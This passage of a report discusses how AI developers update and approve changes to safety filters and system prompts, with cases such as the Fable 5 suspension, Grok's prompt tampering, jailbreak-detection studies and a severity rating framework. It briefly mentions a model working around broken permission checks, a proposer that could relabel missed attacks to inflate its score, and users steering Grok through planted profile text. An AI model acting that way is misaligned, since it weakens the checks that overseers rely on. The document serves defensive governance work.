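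Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the classifier was retrained without them, about 12% of attacks still got past it, counting seen types and variants together, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

All five methods made the systems refuse more harmless requests from WildChat, and retraining the screening classifier added the fewest refusals. That result may be too favourable, because the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly have adapted to that collection. The same update could block more harmless requests on other traffic, such as programming.

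The experiment also measured speed by the number of examples seen, whereas in an emergency the developer needs to know how many hours a fix will take. It assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is often the hard part. Peng and colleagues consider rapid updates best suited to misuse where each success does little damage or the attacker needs a long series of answers. Updating the rules after a successful jailbreak is too late if a single answer can do great harm.

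Fixes also become less effective as attacks change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks but missed 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week on its own labels for the previous week's requests. With the false-block rate held at 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, and having people label every request did no better.

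This worked because the attacks changed slowly. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which the researchers sampled according to their popularity on a website, so new attacks often resembled ones the detector had been trained on. The researchers also assumed attackers were not adapting to the detector. The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attempts from two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the data. Emergencies often begin with an unfamiliar attack, so weekly retraining can reduce the number of emergencies but is not a reliable way to end one.

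A second tool caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. When a request produces a harmful answer, this tool replaces the harmful part with ten other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers those too. It detects a jailbreak by its effect instead of its wording. Its false-alarm rate was 1%, which would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day at the hypothetical service with 10 million daily requests. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, who could then add confirmed attacks to the detector's training data.

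Newer tests show how well updated safeguards resist attacks, but they don't isolate the effect of an emergency update. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. It looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200.

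Fable 5 had received an emergency classifier update a few weeks earlier. FAR.AI's result is weak evidence of that update's effect, because it includes no comparison with the previous version and the update targeted a narrow bypass. A good result also doesn't last indefinitely, so developers will keep needing emergency fixes. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers models released as recently as November 2026, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

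### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government imposed export controls, effective immediately, that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

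Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic considers whatever gets through too vague to help an attacker.

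The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

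If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass was barely an emergency, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The government may not have known that when it acted. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and its underlying model was better at hacking than any other, so it was defensible to treat an unexplained bypass as serious. The suspension was still very disruptive, because it took the model away from every user, including those who never asked about security. Editing the filters could not have satisfied the order, which restricted who could use the models rather than what they could ask.

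Because the model was offline, nobody could use the bypass during the repair, and the only downside of further testing was a longer wait for customers. Anthropic therefore had time for outside testing that a developer patching a live filter might have to postpone.

The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no figure for variants of that technique, and in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, updated filters were noticeably weaker against variants. Anthropic also does not report how much the false-block rate rose, so outsiders cannot weigh the new classifier's added protection against the additional false blocks.

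### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common rating scale. In July, Anthropic published a draft that scores a jailbreak on four characteristics and uses the total to assign it to one of five levels. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

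The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The Forum's framework scores each of the four parts from zero to three.

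| Part | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The model is about as capable in an attack as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
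| Ease of discovery | Finding the jailbreak takes heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two parts measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other parts can change the rating. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but the developer should deal with it through ordinary policies. The Forum is accepting comments on the framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

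A finished scale could help staff estimate h in the decision rule, because it covers both what an attacker gains and how soon others could do the same. It would not help them estimate how likely a fix is to be faulty, or how much harm a faulty fix would do. The scale also applies only to hacking, so a developer would need a separate way to rate a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon.

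Anthropic's draft lets staff raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. A manager therefore cannot lower an inconvenient rating directly, but could still press for lower scores on its four parts. The Fable 5 bypass might have scored zero for capability gain, in which case the draft would have required no further scoring. That score may well be right, but the company whose product was suspended supplied both the scale and most of the evidence, so independent scorers would make such a rating more credible.

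Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A high score for capability gain and ease of deployment would be a better trigger for an emergency change, because a developer should not wait for that much damage before starting one. A quick release process also helps little if a report goes unread for a weekend. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has opened a programme for outside researchers to report suspected hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5.

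### A prompt edit before a model rollback

Rule changes can also limit the damage from faulty weights. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored the update for two days and by Sunday had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night staff edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

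Editing the prompt before rolling back the model was sensible because the edit could take effect quickly. OpenAI still needed the rollback because a prompt edit could not undo the model's training. The company does not report how much the edit helped, or whether staff removed it after restoring the old model. They should have at least reconsidered it, because an instruction written for one model can affect another differently, as Anthropic later found with Claude Code's length limits.

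The original launch was less urgent. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users would have been no worse off if the company had spent another week investigating the testers' doubts. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements look good.

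### Emergency access

Staff can make an emergency fix only if they can reach the controls. During its outages of November and December 2025, Cloudflare found that its own security systems kept engineers from tools they needed, and that some internal systems had failed along with the network. In November, customers who were not already logged in also could not reach their settings through the dashboard, because the login page relied on Cloudflare's own bot-detection tool, which was down.

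Many companies have "break glass" procedures, which let certain staff temporarily give themselves extra access. At Cloudflare, only a handful of people had this access, and it covered few tools. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff on 18 key services. It tested them in small teams, then held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026.

AI developers can trap themselves in the same way. Suppose engineers edit a filter through an internal assistant whose requests pass through that filter. If a bad update makes the filter block everything, it also blocks the engineers' attempt to repair it. A drill in which staff restore an old filter without their usual tools would expose this problem. It would also show how long a restoration takes, which the developer needs to know to estimate how much damage a faulty fix could do.

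Each additional account with emergency access is one more that an attacker could steal or an employee could misuse. A developer can reduce this risk by making the access expire within hours and alerting a second person whenever someone uses it. For a filter against catastrophic misuse, the developer could also let one engineer restore the last approved version but require two to switch the filter off.

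### Temporary rules that become permanent

An emergency rule can easily outlast the emergency. Removing it loosens the safety rules, so it requires a review that nobody is in a hurry to do, and whoever approves the removal may get the blame for the next attack. The users it blocks by mistake may not know that it was meant to be temporary. If an emergency rule at the hypothetical service blocks an extra 0.1% of requests, leaving it in place for 90 days after the threat passes causes about 900,000 needless blocks.

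An expiry date helps, but what happens on that date should depend on whether the change loosened or tightened a rule. If staff loosened a rule, for example by exempting a customer or disabling a slow filter, the old rule should return automatically. If they tightened one, automatic expiry could reopen a vulnerability that attackers still know about. The tighter rule should therefore stay in force until a reviewer approves it as a normal change, replaces it or removes it. A named person should be responsible for getting that decision made.

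The reviewer should also re-rate the original jailbreak, because Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework both measure capability gain against the tools available at the time.

When Anthropic introduced the emergency classifier for Fable 5, it promised to reduce the extra false blocks but set no date. It has since loosened other restrictions, including the biology filter in August 2026. Its hacking filters for Fable 5.1 interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often than Fable 5's did, but that figure covers all the hacking filters together, so it does not show whether the emergency classifier's extra false blocks have stopped.

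## Who may approve a rule change

Whoever writes a rule change cannot release it alone, even in an emergency. Under this principle, called *separation of duties*, an employee who wants to do harm has to find an accomplice or deceive a reviewer.

A company can require this review in its policy or build it into the release system. If only the policy requires it, an engineer can skip it and still change the live rule, and managers may find out only afterwards or never. If the release system enforces it, a change can't go live until a second account approves it. The system has to enforce this on every route to the live rule, including direct database edits. Each approval also has to apply to one exact version, or an engineer could get a harmless edit approved and then add a line to it. If one administrator can switch the requirement off, the company still depends on that person's honesty.

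The reviewer need not be senior or come from another department. Forsgren, Humble and Kim argue in *Accelerate*, a book on software delivery, that a colleague on the same team can review a change either before or immediately after the author commits it to the shared code. Reviewing afterwards is reasonable if the change still has to go through a release step, but it is too late for a prompt that goes live as soon as someone saves it.

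### Three changes to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The company reversed the change after users complained, but did not say how long it had been live. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved and that the system was working as it should, since anyone could read the prompt. However, users caught the change only after it had affected answers. Babuschkin's posts don't make clear whether the employee broke a review rule or xAI had none.

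By May xAI did have a review process for prompt changes. That month, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said its review process "was circumvented", but not by whom or how. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change by the time of its statement on 15 May, so the change lasted less than two days. Grok's replies attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but they are not evidence of who made it.

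The July case was worse, and its cause is less clear. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the bot's code on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI found these lines by removing parts of the instructions and testing the results, much as Anthropic did with Claude Code. The update was live for 16 hours. In the quoted passages, xAI does not say whether anyone had approved it. The company called the effect unintended, but a fully approved change can also have unintended effects. A reviewer who checked only prompt edits might never have seen this update, because it was a change to code.

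xAI had also edited Grok's published prompt that day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that the new version told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) at first suspected these lines, then found that the ones xAI blamed did not appear anywhere in its published prompt history. Willison also passes on an objection from another programmer, Ian Bicking, that a prompt edit could not have pushed other companies' models that far. If Bicking is right, Grok's training gave it little protection against a bad prompt, and xAI needed stricter approval for prompt edits than its competitors did.

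### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

For a while, xAI partly kept its promise to publish its prompts. In mid-July 2025 it published further fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub, including an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. But Willison reports that staff updated the collection by hand, so it could differ from the prompts in use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, gives December 2025 as the date of the last update. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, also showed about six months without an update. The prompts in use seem likely to have changed during that time, given how often they changed in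 2025.

There is less evidence about the other two promises. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that xAI introduced 24-hour monitoring and additional review, but gives no source. The July timeline raises doubts about the monitoring. xAI says it noticed the offensive answers on the morning of 8 July, but the 16-hour period that began at 11 p.m. lasted until 3 p.m., so the bot kept posting for roughly three hours or more after xAI noticed. A monitoring team needs the authority to switch the bot off while others look for the cause.

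### Controls and audit records

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal systems that many companies also use. Under *configuration change control* (CM-3), an organisation reviews each proposed change, approves or rejects it, and keeps a record. Under *impact analysis* (CM-4), it works out the security and privacy effects before making the change. *Access restrictions for change* (CM-5) limit who can make the change, and AC-5 covers separation of duties.

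These controls would have helped with different parts of the Grok cases. The February change went ahead without change control. In May, xAI had a review process, but its access restrictions did not stop someone from bypassing it. In July, a good impact analysis would have identified which instructions the new code loaded.

NIST also describes *dual authorisation*, in which the system carries out a change only after two qualified people approve it. This is an optional addition to CM-5, and an organisation can meet any of NIST's three standard security baselines without it. A developer should add it for changes to a filter against catastrophic misuse.

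NIST's control on the content of audit records (AU-3) covers what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it turned out and who was involved. A record of a rule change needs more detail, as in this invented entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Hacking blocklist, version 41 replaces version 40; exact copies of both stored |
| Type of change | Normal; looser |
| Reason | An entry was blocking homework questions about computer networks |
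| Author | Engineer A, from a draft by an AI model (name and version recorded) |
| Approver | Safety reviewer B, at 14:10, for version 41 only |
| Evidence | Test results, version of the test set, and a list of newly allowed requests |
| Release | 1% of traffic at 15:00, 10% at 16:00, all traffic at 17:00 |
| Checks skipped | None |
| Next review | In 30 days, by reviewer B |

A complete record like this would let a company in xAI's position find out who made a change and which check failed. The system should also record attempts it refused, since somebody who tries three times to bypass a review may succeed on the fourth. The people who make changes must not be able to edit the log, and NIST has a separate control for protecting logs (AU-9).

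Storing every conversation would make a rule's effects easier to trace, but it would create a privacy risk. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's routine metrics contain identifiers and totals instead of conversation text. When staff need the text for debugging, they keep a sample, remove or reduce sensitive content, restrict access and delete the sample after a set period. As a result, investigators may not be able to read every affected conversation.

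### Choosing an approver

An approver needs to understand the change, have time to examine it and be free to reject it. Few possible approvers meet all three conditions.

| Approver | Main strength | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | Knows the system and can respond within minutes | May share the author's assumptions and deadlines | Every change |
| Safety team | Knows the attacks and the safety argument | Managers may overrule it | Looser rules and retrained classifiers |
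| Change board | Sees conflicts between teams' plans | Meets infrequently and may not understand the details | Large changes that affect several teams |
| Outside evaluator | Does not answer to the product's managers | Needs access and time, and usually depends on the developer for both | Changes to major safeguards |
| Regulator | Can forbid a release | Slow, with few staff for frequent edits | Plans for future changes and the most dangerous loosening |

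A safety team's approval means little if the team cannot refuse. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safeguards. The Institute also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A former xAI engineer alleges that he was fired after raising safety concerns about Grok (Mullick, 2026). If true, this would give xAI's remaining staff a strong reason not to object.

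Separation of duties protects mainly against individuals acting alone. If a chief executive wants a filter loosened, two employees can follow the order and give the approvals the release system requires. An outside evaluator can make such a decision harder to hide, but only a regulator or a court can forbid it.

### The evidence on change boards

The best-known research on whether approval from outside a software team prevents failures comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme at Google Cloud. Its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) draws on six years of surveys of more than 31,000 professionals. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, the researchers found no evidence that more formal, external review was associated with a lower *change fail rate*, the share of changes that cause a failure in service, but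 it was associated with slower delivery. Their data also supported a possible explanation of how approval boards could make failures more common, which is that teams facing slow approval save up their changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

DORA recommends approving changes through peer review, supported by automated tests and monitoring. It would reserve change boards for coordinating work between teams and for business decisions, such as whether launching earlier is worth the extra risk.

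The surveys cannot show that boards are useless, because respondents reported their own companies' practices and results, and nobody assigned boards at random. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, so companies with unreliable systems may be more likely to have boards. That would make boards look worse than they are. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a finding that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. But DORA's performance categories count speed as well as reliability, so the figure partly reflects the time approvals take.

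*Implementing technology change*, a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analysed over a million changes that financial firms made to live systems in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 major ones. Change boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The FCA questions whether such boards provide much assurance. They may still have helped, since engineers may fix or withdraw a weak proposal before a meeting, and major changes would probably fail more often than others under any process.

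Some of the FCA's other results support DORA. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer problems. But firms with governance arrangements more than a year old also had fewer incidents, and the FCA warns that peer review is prone to human error. The FCA's averages imply a sample of only about 25 to 30 firms, so comparisons between firms are not very precise.

Fleming's *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* reports a newer survey of financial companies by Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing changes. Companies requiring one approval had median delivery scores three times as high as those requiring six. Companies that used committees drawn from several departments scored 40–60% lower than those with complicated approval chains but no committee. Delivery was faster when the team's own manager was among the approvers, perhaps because other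 departments respond sooner to managers. The survey measured speed, so it doesn't show whether committees prevent failures.

### Rare and severe harm

Most failures in these studies were visible. If a bank's payment system stops working, customers complain and somebody records an incident. False allows often go unnoticed, so a low change fail rate is weak evidence that they are rare.

A board could greatly reduce the number of dangerous holes, but they may be too rare for a study to detect the reduction. Suppose one rule change in 1,000 opens a dangerous hole, and a board would halve that rate. If 1.6% of changes fail overall, the board would lower that figure only to 1.55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in dangerous holes from 0.1% to 0.05%, a study would need about 47,000 changes reviewed by a board and another 47,000 that were not. A developer that made 20 changes a week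 would take about 45 years to make 47,000. The researchers would also have to find every hole, including those that attackers kept secret.

The finding that boards don't lower ordinary failure rates is therefore weak evidence about rules that guard against catastrophe. The reasons DORA gives are more useful. Large batches are hard to review whatever the rule does, and a committee that spends five minutes on a filter edit is unlikely to notice that it lets through a new kind of attack. When loosening a rule would be dangerous, one or two specialists with time to attack the new version and the power to reject it are a better choice. A peer's approval is usually enough for a new blocklist entry that stops spam.

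### Rule changes drafted by AI

AI systems already write some of these rules. Pal and colleagues report that a model reads the code of each new Uber agent, including its tools and system prompt, and drafts the first list of allowed requests. Later, an automated proposer groups the guardrail's mistakes and suggests edits to a new draft. The proposer cannot change the labels on test examples, approve its own proposals or alter live policy, and its drafts go through the same human review as any other edit.

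The ban on changing labels matters because a proposer could otherwise raise its score by relabeling a missed attack as a legitimate request, without changing the guardrail. Developers should enforce such limits through the permissions on the proposer's account, since an instruction not to touch live policy is only a prompt, which the proposer might not follow. Anthropic has caught Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks in rare cases.

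Attackers may also try to influence the drafts, since a proposer that learns from live traffic reads text they wrote. Some of it may contain instructions such as "treat requests with this phrase as legitimate". IBTimes UK reports that in August 2026 X users got Grok to repeat accusations against Musk by putting the accusations in their profiles and asking the bot to read them out. Uber's limit on examples from any one source makes such manipulation harder, but someone with many accounts could get around it.

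The argument for letting AI approve changes as well is that people cannot keep up. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI increases the amount of work software teams deliver, often while reducing stability, so reviewers have more changes to check and each may need more care. An AI reviewer can read every line at any hour and compare thousands of old and new decisions. It may well be more careful than a person approving the fortieth edit of the day.

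However, a second model adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a human reviewer catches 60% of faulty edits. An AI reviewer that independently caught 60% of the rest would raise the total to 84%. If it shared the drafter's blind spots and caught only 20% of the rest, the total would be 68%. Using a model from another developer may help, though models trained on similar text can still share errors. Weng and colleagues found that AI judges' verdicts can also depend on a policy's wording. A model that reviews the rules on its own tools and permissions also helps decide how tightly people control it, which is unwise while developers cannot reliably verify its aims.

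A developer can get much of the benefit of AI review by letting AI reviewers reject changes more freely than they approve them. Fixed tests can approve a new signature that falls within a plan people have already accepted, and an AI reviewer can stop it if something looks wrong. A person should approve anything that loosens a rule. An AI reviewer's rejection should not be final, because the reviewer may be wrong about an urgent fix. If a filter is blocking questions about overdoses and the AI reviewer rejects the repair, two people should be able to release the repair anyway, with their names and reasons in the audit record.

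## Telling deployers and users that a rule has changed

The people who approve a rule change usually work for the provider, but the change also takes effect in every product built on the model, and the deployers of those products haven't planned for it. Suppose a deployer tests its product in May and the provider changes a filter in June. The May results no longer apply to the product customers are using, but the model's name in the deployer's code hasn't changed, so the deployer has no obvious reason to test again.

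In *Updates to content filtering*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, Donoher (2025) describes running software that used GPT-4, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, to convert incident reports into structured data. In July, Azure's self-harm filter blocked the same prompt about 60% of the time, probably because the reports described injuries. A few weeks later the prompt passed consistently, although Donoher had changed neither the prompt nor the filter settings. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft has no public changelog for the filter. The new behaviour suited Donoher, who still worried that another "stealth" change could bring the problem back.

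Deployers can also find it hard to tell whose change is responsible. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a developer at LG Electronics reported that Azure had begun to allow requests it used to block as violent, such as one for news about Yemen. The developer could not tell whether the filter had become more accurate, become less sensitive, or had a temporary fault. Microsoft's support staff recommended filter settings and closed the case without explaining the difference, so LG's own configuration may have been the cause.

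### What a pinned version leaves out

Version pinning means requesting a fixed version of a model, which the provider cannot replace until the deployer asks for another. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises not to update the weights behind an existing identifier, such as claude-opus-5. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which turns the model's predictions into text. Anthropic says that updates to these occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour, but the biology update of August 2026 was more than minor for a deployer with a medical product.

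OpenAI also has some rules that are not tied to a model version. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may change its criteria for restricting users as usage evolves or new models come out. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily revoke access to its models with the strongest hacking abilities when suspicious traffic exceeds certain thresholds, but does not give their values. If the deployer has not assigned an identifier to each of its users, the whole organisation can lose access. Lowering a threshold could therefore take a deployer's product offline because of a few of its customers, even if the model has not changed.

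Some model names are not pinned to a fixed version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company pointed the name "chat-latest" at a newer model on 24 November. It recommends that products use the GPT-6.2 family instead.

Deployers can keep using a fixed version of rules they control. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers build their own guardrails, and its *Deploy your guardrail* describes each version as a snapshot that the customer's application calls. AWS also offers an older and a newer tier of detection, and its *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* suggests that customers whose thresholds suit the older tier can stay on it until they have retested those thresholds. Providers can therefore give deployers some control over when a filter changes, at least for filters that protect the deployer's own product.

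### Testing from the deployer's side

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that deployers treat a hosted model like any other software component that may change. The deployer first writes a production contract, a list of measurable requirements for the model's behaviour. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately, as Uber does with its test pools. Finally, a compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and sends any violation to a person before the deployer adopts the update. For a coding assistant, the contract might require that over 95% of database code passes its tests, that all structured output has the correct format, and that no code fails a security check.

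The researchers tried this on seven Claude models, from Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each one three to five times by hand in Anthropic's web interface. The authentication and database functions stayed stable, but the formatting changed. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, for example, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Either change could break a product that expects a fixed format, even if the new model is better overall.

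Most of these differences are between models with different names, which a deployer can choose not to adopt. The study's own evidence of a silent change is a single database function, which passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. That could easily be chance. A prompt that fails in one run out of five will pass all five runs on one day and fail at least one of five the next about 22% of the time. Chishti and colleagues take a better example from Anthropic's account of faults in August 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests without any change to the programming interface.

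A compatibility gate can stop an update only if the deployer can refuse it. When a provider changes a filter behind a pinned name, the change is live before the deployer's tests can detect it, so the tests can only alert the deployer. The deployer can then rewrite its prompt or switch to another model. To detect such changes early, it has to run the tests on a schedule, perhaps daily, instead of waiting for a new version.

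Deployers testing a safety filter also need to send requests close to what it forbids, which a provider may mistake for an attack. A daily set of hacking prompts could count towards OpenAI's thresholds. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company charges for some refusals, including those on biology, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Deployers could test more safely if providers let them register their test traffic.

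### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

The main argument against telling people about a rule is that some will use the information to evade it. Anthropic acted on this argument in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with the covert safeguard against building competing frontier models, which covered work such as building systems to train large models or designing AI chips. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would make the model less effective at these tasks by methods such as altering the prompt, steering internal activations or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

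Anthropic introduced the restriction because it feared speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards, and because its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from eroding the US lead in advanced chips and software.

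Anthropic gave a different reason for hiding the safeguard. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false blocks. This makes some sense, because users who see a refusal will reword the request until it passes, and the filter has to be broad enough to catch the rewordings. If they get a mediocre answer instead, they may not realise there is anything to evade.

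But Anthropic had described the safeguard in a public 319-page system card, so a competitor could read about it and compare Fable 5's answers with another model's. People who had not read the card were the most likely to be misled.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collects objections to the covert limits. Many critics thought a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.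 Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, expected the policy to slow research on diseases such as cancer.

The objection to secrecy is stronger than the 0.03% traffic figure makes it seem. At the hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day, that is 3,000 weakened answers a day. A researcher who gets one by mistake may abandon a good idea because the model made it look unworkable, whereas a researcher who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. Users also can't report a false positive they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost its best source of evidence about whether the safeguard was as precise as it believed. And anyone working on machine learning had reason to doubt every disappointing answer, including those the safeguard had not affected.

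On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false blocks while it refined the classifiers. Making the safeguard visible was probably worth that risk, because users can work around a mistake they know about. The change did not satisfy those who opposed the restriction itself, such as Willison, who would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely. Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate and only the secrecy a serious mistake.

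Anthropic has not published a before-and-after comparison of false blocks. As of September 2026, it listed this safeguard among those with low volumes of false positives. That does not show the safeguard is accurate, because a filter that affects 0.03% of traffic will have a low volume of false positives even if many of its blocks are wrong.

OpenAI's gap in notifying users was less deliberate. When classifiers flagged requests to GPT-5.3-Codex as suspected hacking, OpenAI sent them to the weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says developers could see the substitute model in their request logs, but at first only a test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice. OpenAI planned to add notices to its other products within days. It would have been better to have them ready before the rerouting began.

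### Forms of notice

Deployers need to know when a rule changed and which requests it affects, while attackers gain most from the exact pattern, the threshold or a copy of the classifier to practise on. Attackers can often discover that a filter has changed by resending an old jailbreak, so announcing the date tells them little new.

| Form of notice | What it offers deployers | Use in an emergency | Help to attackers |
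|---|---|---|---|
| Changelog | The date and general effect of a change | Good; a short entry at release, with details later | Little, unless it describes the vulnerability |
| Published prompts | The exact wording of instructions | Publish after the danger has passed if the wording reveals the attack | Some; they can look for gaps in the wording |
| Reason code for each refusal | The policy behind a particular block | Good, if the codes already exist | Some; they learn which filter to work on |
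| Advance warning | Time to test and adapt | Poor for closing a hole | A lot, if it reveals a hole that is still open |
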